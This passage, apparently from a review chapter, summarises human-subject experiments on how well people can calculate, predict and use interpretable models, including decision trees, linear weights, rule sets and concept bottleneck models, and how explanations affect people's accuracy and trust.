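A researcher can work out a formula's length or a predictor's complexity class without involving human readers. Experiments with people measure whether readers get the right answer, how long they take, and whether they notice when the model is wrong. Most experiments comparing forms of predictor date from 2020 or earlier and use small models whose inputs are ordinary numbers or facts, with no encoder to detect concepts. A large test of full CBMs appeared only in September 2026.

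### Calculating an output by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression is a weighted sum with a cut-off, so it works like a linear head with two classes. The inputs had names such as "a" and "b" so that participants couldn't use background knowledge.

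Participants first calculated a model's yes-or-no output for one input. The researchers then slightly changed one of the input's values and asked for the new output. For the logistic regression and the neural network, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for redoing them.

| Model | Calculated the output correctly | Predicted the output after a change | Both correct |
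|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. Participants did significantly better with trees than with either of the other models on every measure. They predicted the effect of a change no better than guessing with the neural network. The gap between logistic regression and the neural network in the first column could be due to chance.

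Participants needed only one weight to work out the effect of changing one input to a weighted sum, yet 38% got it wrong. The way the researchers presented the models may partly explain this. The tree was a diagram that participants could trace from top to bottom. The logistic regression was a worksheet that asked them to multiply numbers such as −218 and 0.2, add up the results and calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)). This last step was unnecessary, because the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. A linear head over hard concepts is also much easier to calculate, since each concept contributes either its full weight or nothing. The advantage of trees might therefore be smaller for predictors over concepts.

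Participants also became less accurate with trees as the number of operations grew. Some took more than 30 minutes to calculate a neural network's output, and they consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed over 100 operations. Slack and colleagues didn't test other models of that size, so the failures could come from the number of operations or from the type of model. A linear head over CUB's 112 concepts also needs more than 100 operations.

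### Tables, trees and rules

Other experiments have produced conflicting results about which form is easiest to read. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarizes several of them. In a 2011 credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, people preferred decision tables to other kinds of classifier and were more accurate with them. In a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues, which used games, people preferred trees to tables. A table, a tree and a set of rules can all express the same decision, so these differences probably come from the layout and the task.

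Lage and colleagues varied the complexity of rules while keeping their form fixed. They recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367, mainly excluding those who failed the practice questions. The rules described which foods or medicines suited invented aliens under various conditions. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one condition would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

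Each extra line in the rules added about 1 second to the response time. Each extra combination of conditions that appeared repeatedly in the rules added about 6 seconds. Replacing such a combination with a name defined on a separate line made the rules shorter, but participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the conditions were written out in full.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. But participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, and people who struggled with the practice questions had already been excluded, so this doesn't show that complexity is harmless. Participants did make more mistakes when judging the effect of a changed condition than when choosing a recommendation.

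The result on named combinations matters for predictors that build intermediate concepts. In the fox example, a designer can define m as "both white and brown fur" and use it in a short formula, but readers then have to look up what m means. Familiar names may help, and "two-coloured" would probably be easier to use than "logic neuron 17". Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes worked through a program faster when they recognized its intermediate terms.

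### When people can see the weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. The versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

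In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the reported test statistic). Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with the groups who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model didn't make people use it better. Participants would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately by copying the model's price. But the group that saw a model's two weights followed its prices no more closely than the group whose model had eight hidden weights.

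The researchers also included apartments that the model priced much too high. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The table shows how seeing the model's weights affected people's ability to correct that price. The effect sizes are again approximate conversions of the reported statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Effect of visible weights |
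|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | smaller corrections, by 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | smaller corrections, by 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | no guess about the model's prediction | smaller corrections, by 0.4 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | message pointing out the unusual layout | no significant difference |

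Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In support of this, people corrected the price equally well with and without visible weights once a message drew attention to the bathrooms. Asking for an independent estimate first may have helped for a similar reason. They recommend testing interfaces that warn about unusual cases and hide the weights until a user asks for them.

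The weights did contain the information needed to find the mistake, since the researchers used the large weight on bathrooms to design the misleading apartments. A readable predictor may therefore help someone who examines the model in advance more than someone who judges one case after another.

In another experiment, people tried to identify the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports that the simplest explanation, a weighted sum fitted by ridge regression, worked best. The number of features had no detectable effect. A short list of weights may help people predict a model's output but not judge its quality.

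### How many concepts people can handle

Seeing a predictor's arithmetic helps only readers who can recognize the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with 125 people and photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present in each photograph. A computer then used their marks to calculate weighted sums for four possible scenes. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene.

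| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognized | Median time per image | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene with the highest weighted sum matched the model's output. The researchers used only images for which the correct marks would give the right answer, and a computer did the arithmetic, so all the errors in these groups came from recognizing concepts. Even with a fully transparent linear predictor, people's marks led to the wrong scene in more than a third of cases.

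Showing people eight concepts may not have helped them more than showing them examples. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 31 people, and individual accuracy varied so much that a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16 and 21% preferred 32. Only 6% chose 64, although longer explanations matched the model's predictions more often. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. This limit is based mainly on people's preferences, since recognition was already much worse with 16 concepts than with 8. The standard CUB model uses 112 concepts. A sparse head with five concepts per species shortens each explanation, but a reader comparing several species may still have to check many concepts.

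### People working with a concept bottleneck model

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether CBMs help people make better decisions. After exclusions, 363 people in the first study classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 people in the second classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback.

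Both models used six concepts and a logistic regression as the predictor. The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were somewhat subjective, while the bird concepts, such as "striped chest", were easier to check. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten. They compared four conditions:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
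|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label. The model alone would have scored 80%, so even the best groups were only about 3 points more accurate than a person who always accepted its answer.

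Concepts seem to have helped in different ways in the two tasks. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For sparrows that the model misclassified, the published averages imply that people were right only about half the time with concepts and about 69% of the time without support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For sparrows that the model classified correctly, people were right 90% of the time with concepts and 74% without support.

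In the last condition, participants could click on a concept to change it and see whether the predicted label changed. They did this more often when the model had the concept wrong:

| Study | Changed a wrong concept | Changed a correct concept |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% |
| Sparrows | 33% | 5% |

People therefore left most of the wrong concepts uncorrected. The simulated corrections in earlier sections fixed every concept the experimenters had chosen to correct, so real users would probably gain less from being able to intervene. For sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they hadn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

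About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). But the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, and the researchers had no way to exclude similarly unmotivated people from the label-only group.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole result because excluding the people who never edited concepts didn't produce a comparable improvement on emails. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. On sparrows, the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts were 1.98 times the odds without support, and the exclusion raised this ratio to 2.69. But the ratio also rose on emails, from 1.65 to 2.04. A fairer test would assign people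 at random to a version that required them to review the concepts.

The sparrow study also excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 of them from the group without support. If those who remained in that group were unusually attentive, the study may underestimate how much the model helped.

Concepts didn't increase trust. Overall trust scores didn't differ significantly between the three groups that received support. People who edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could do better than a human novice. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median rating was 3.5 for emails and 4 for sparrows, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only group. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items and the people who edited concepts on sparrows were more accurate than the model.

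Seeing wrong concepts may also lead people to reject correct labels. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could only look at the concepts followed correct predictions less often as concept errors increased, while people who could edit them showed no such decline. The difference between these trends was significant, but neither trend was significant by itself, and no image had more than two concept errors.

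### What participants saw of the predictor

Participants in these studies saw six boxes, blue for a detected concept and grey for an undetected one, and read in the instructions which class each concept favoured. They never saw the predictor's weights, so in the condition without editing, the screen would have been identical if an MLP had produced the same labels. The results for that condition are evidence about the value of showing concepts, but they don't show whether a linear predictor is easier to follow than another kind.

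The boxes didn't always determine the label either. The instructions warned that the same combination of boxes could lead to different classifications, because the predictor used graded activations. The linear head for the arctic fox from earlier sections, 2e + w + b − 2.5, shows how this happens:

| Pointed ears (e) | White fur (w) | Brown fur (b) | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.35 | arctic fox |
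| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.30 | other animal |

Two animals could both have blue boxes for pointed ears and white fur and a grey box for brown fur, yet get different predictions. A reader who sees only the boxes can't tell why, even though the head's output is easy to calculate.

Participants could learn something about the predictor indirectly, by editing activations and watching how the label changed. Clicking a box set an activation to its extreme value, so the size of the change depended on where the activation started. An edit that changed the label showed that the concept mattered, but participants couldn't see how large its weight was or how much the activation had changed.

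According to Bogani and colleagues, two earlier studies tested related designs on a much smaller scale. In 2023, with 15 participants per condition, Das and colleagues found that concept-based explanations improved people's play in two games. In 2025, with 13 participants per condition, Furby and colleagues found some evidence that editing a CBM's concepts helped people play blackjack, mainly when the model was inaccurate.

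### Written explanations and trust

None of the experiments described here gave people a weighted sum, a rule and a language model's written analysis of the same concepts. They therefore do not show which form works best for predictors over concepts, or whether fluent text makes people trust a decision without helping them judge it.

Some older evidence suggests that a fuller explanation can have this effect. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust. The study long predates today's language models, which give more fluent explanations and can answer a user's questions.

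People's stated trust in a model can also differ from how much they rely on it. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-feature model's weights reported more confidence in its predictions than those who used the model with eight hidden features, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's. With only a questionnaire, researchers might have concluded that visible weights made people rely on the model more.

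The sparrow study could be adapted to compare the three forms. Every participant would see the same six concepts and the same predicted label, along with a table of contributions, a short rule or a written analysis. The table and the rule would have to come from predictors that give the same labels on the chosen images. A written analysis can be convincing without being faithful, so the study would need enough wrong predictions to show whether people accept them more often when they come with fluent text. Researchers could also ask participants to predict the label after one concept changes. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people shown the neural network did no better than chance on this kind of question.
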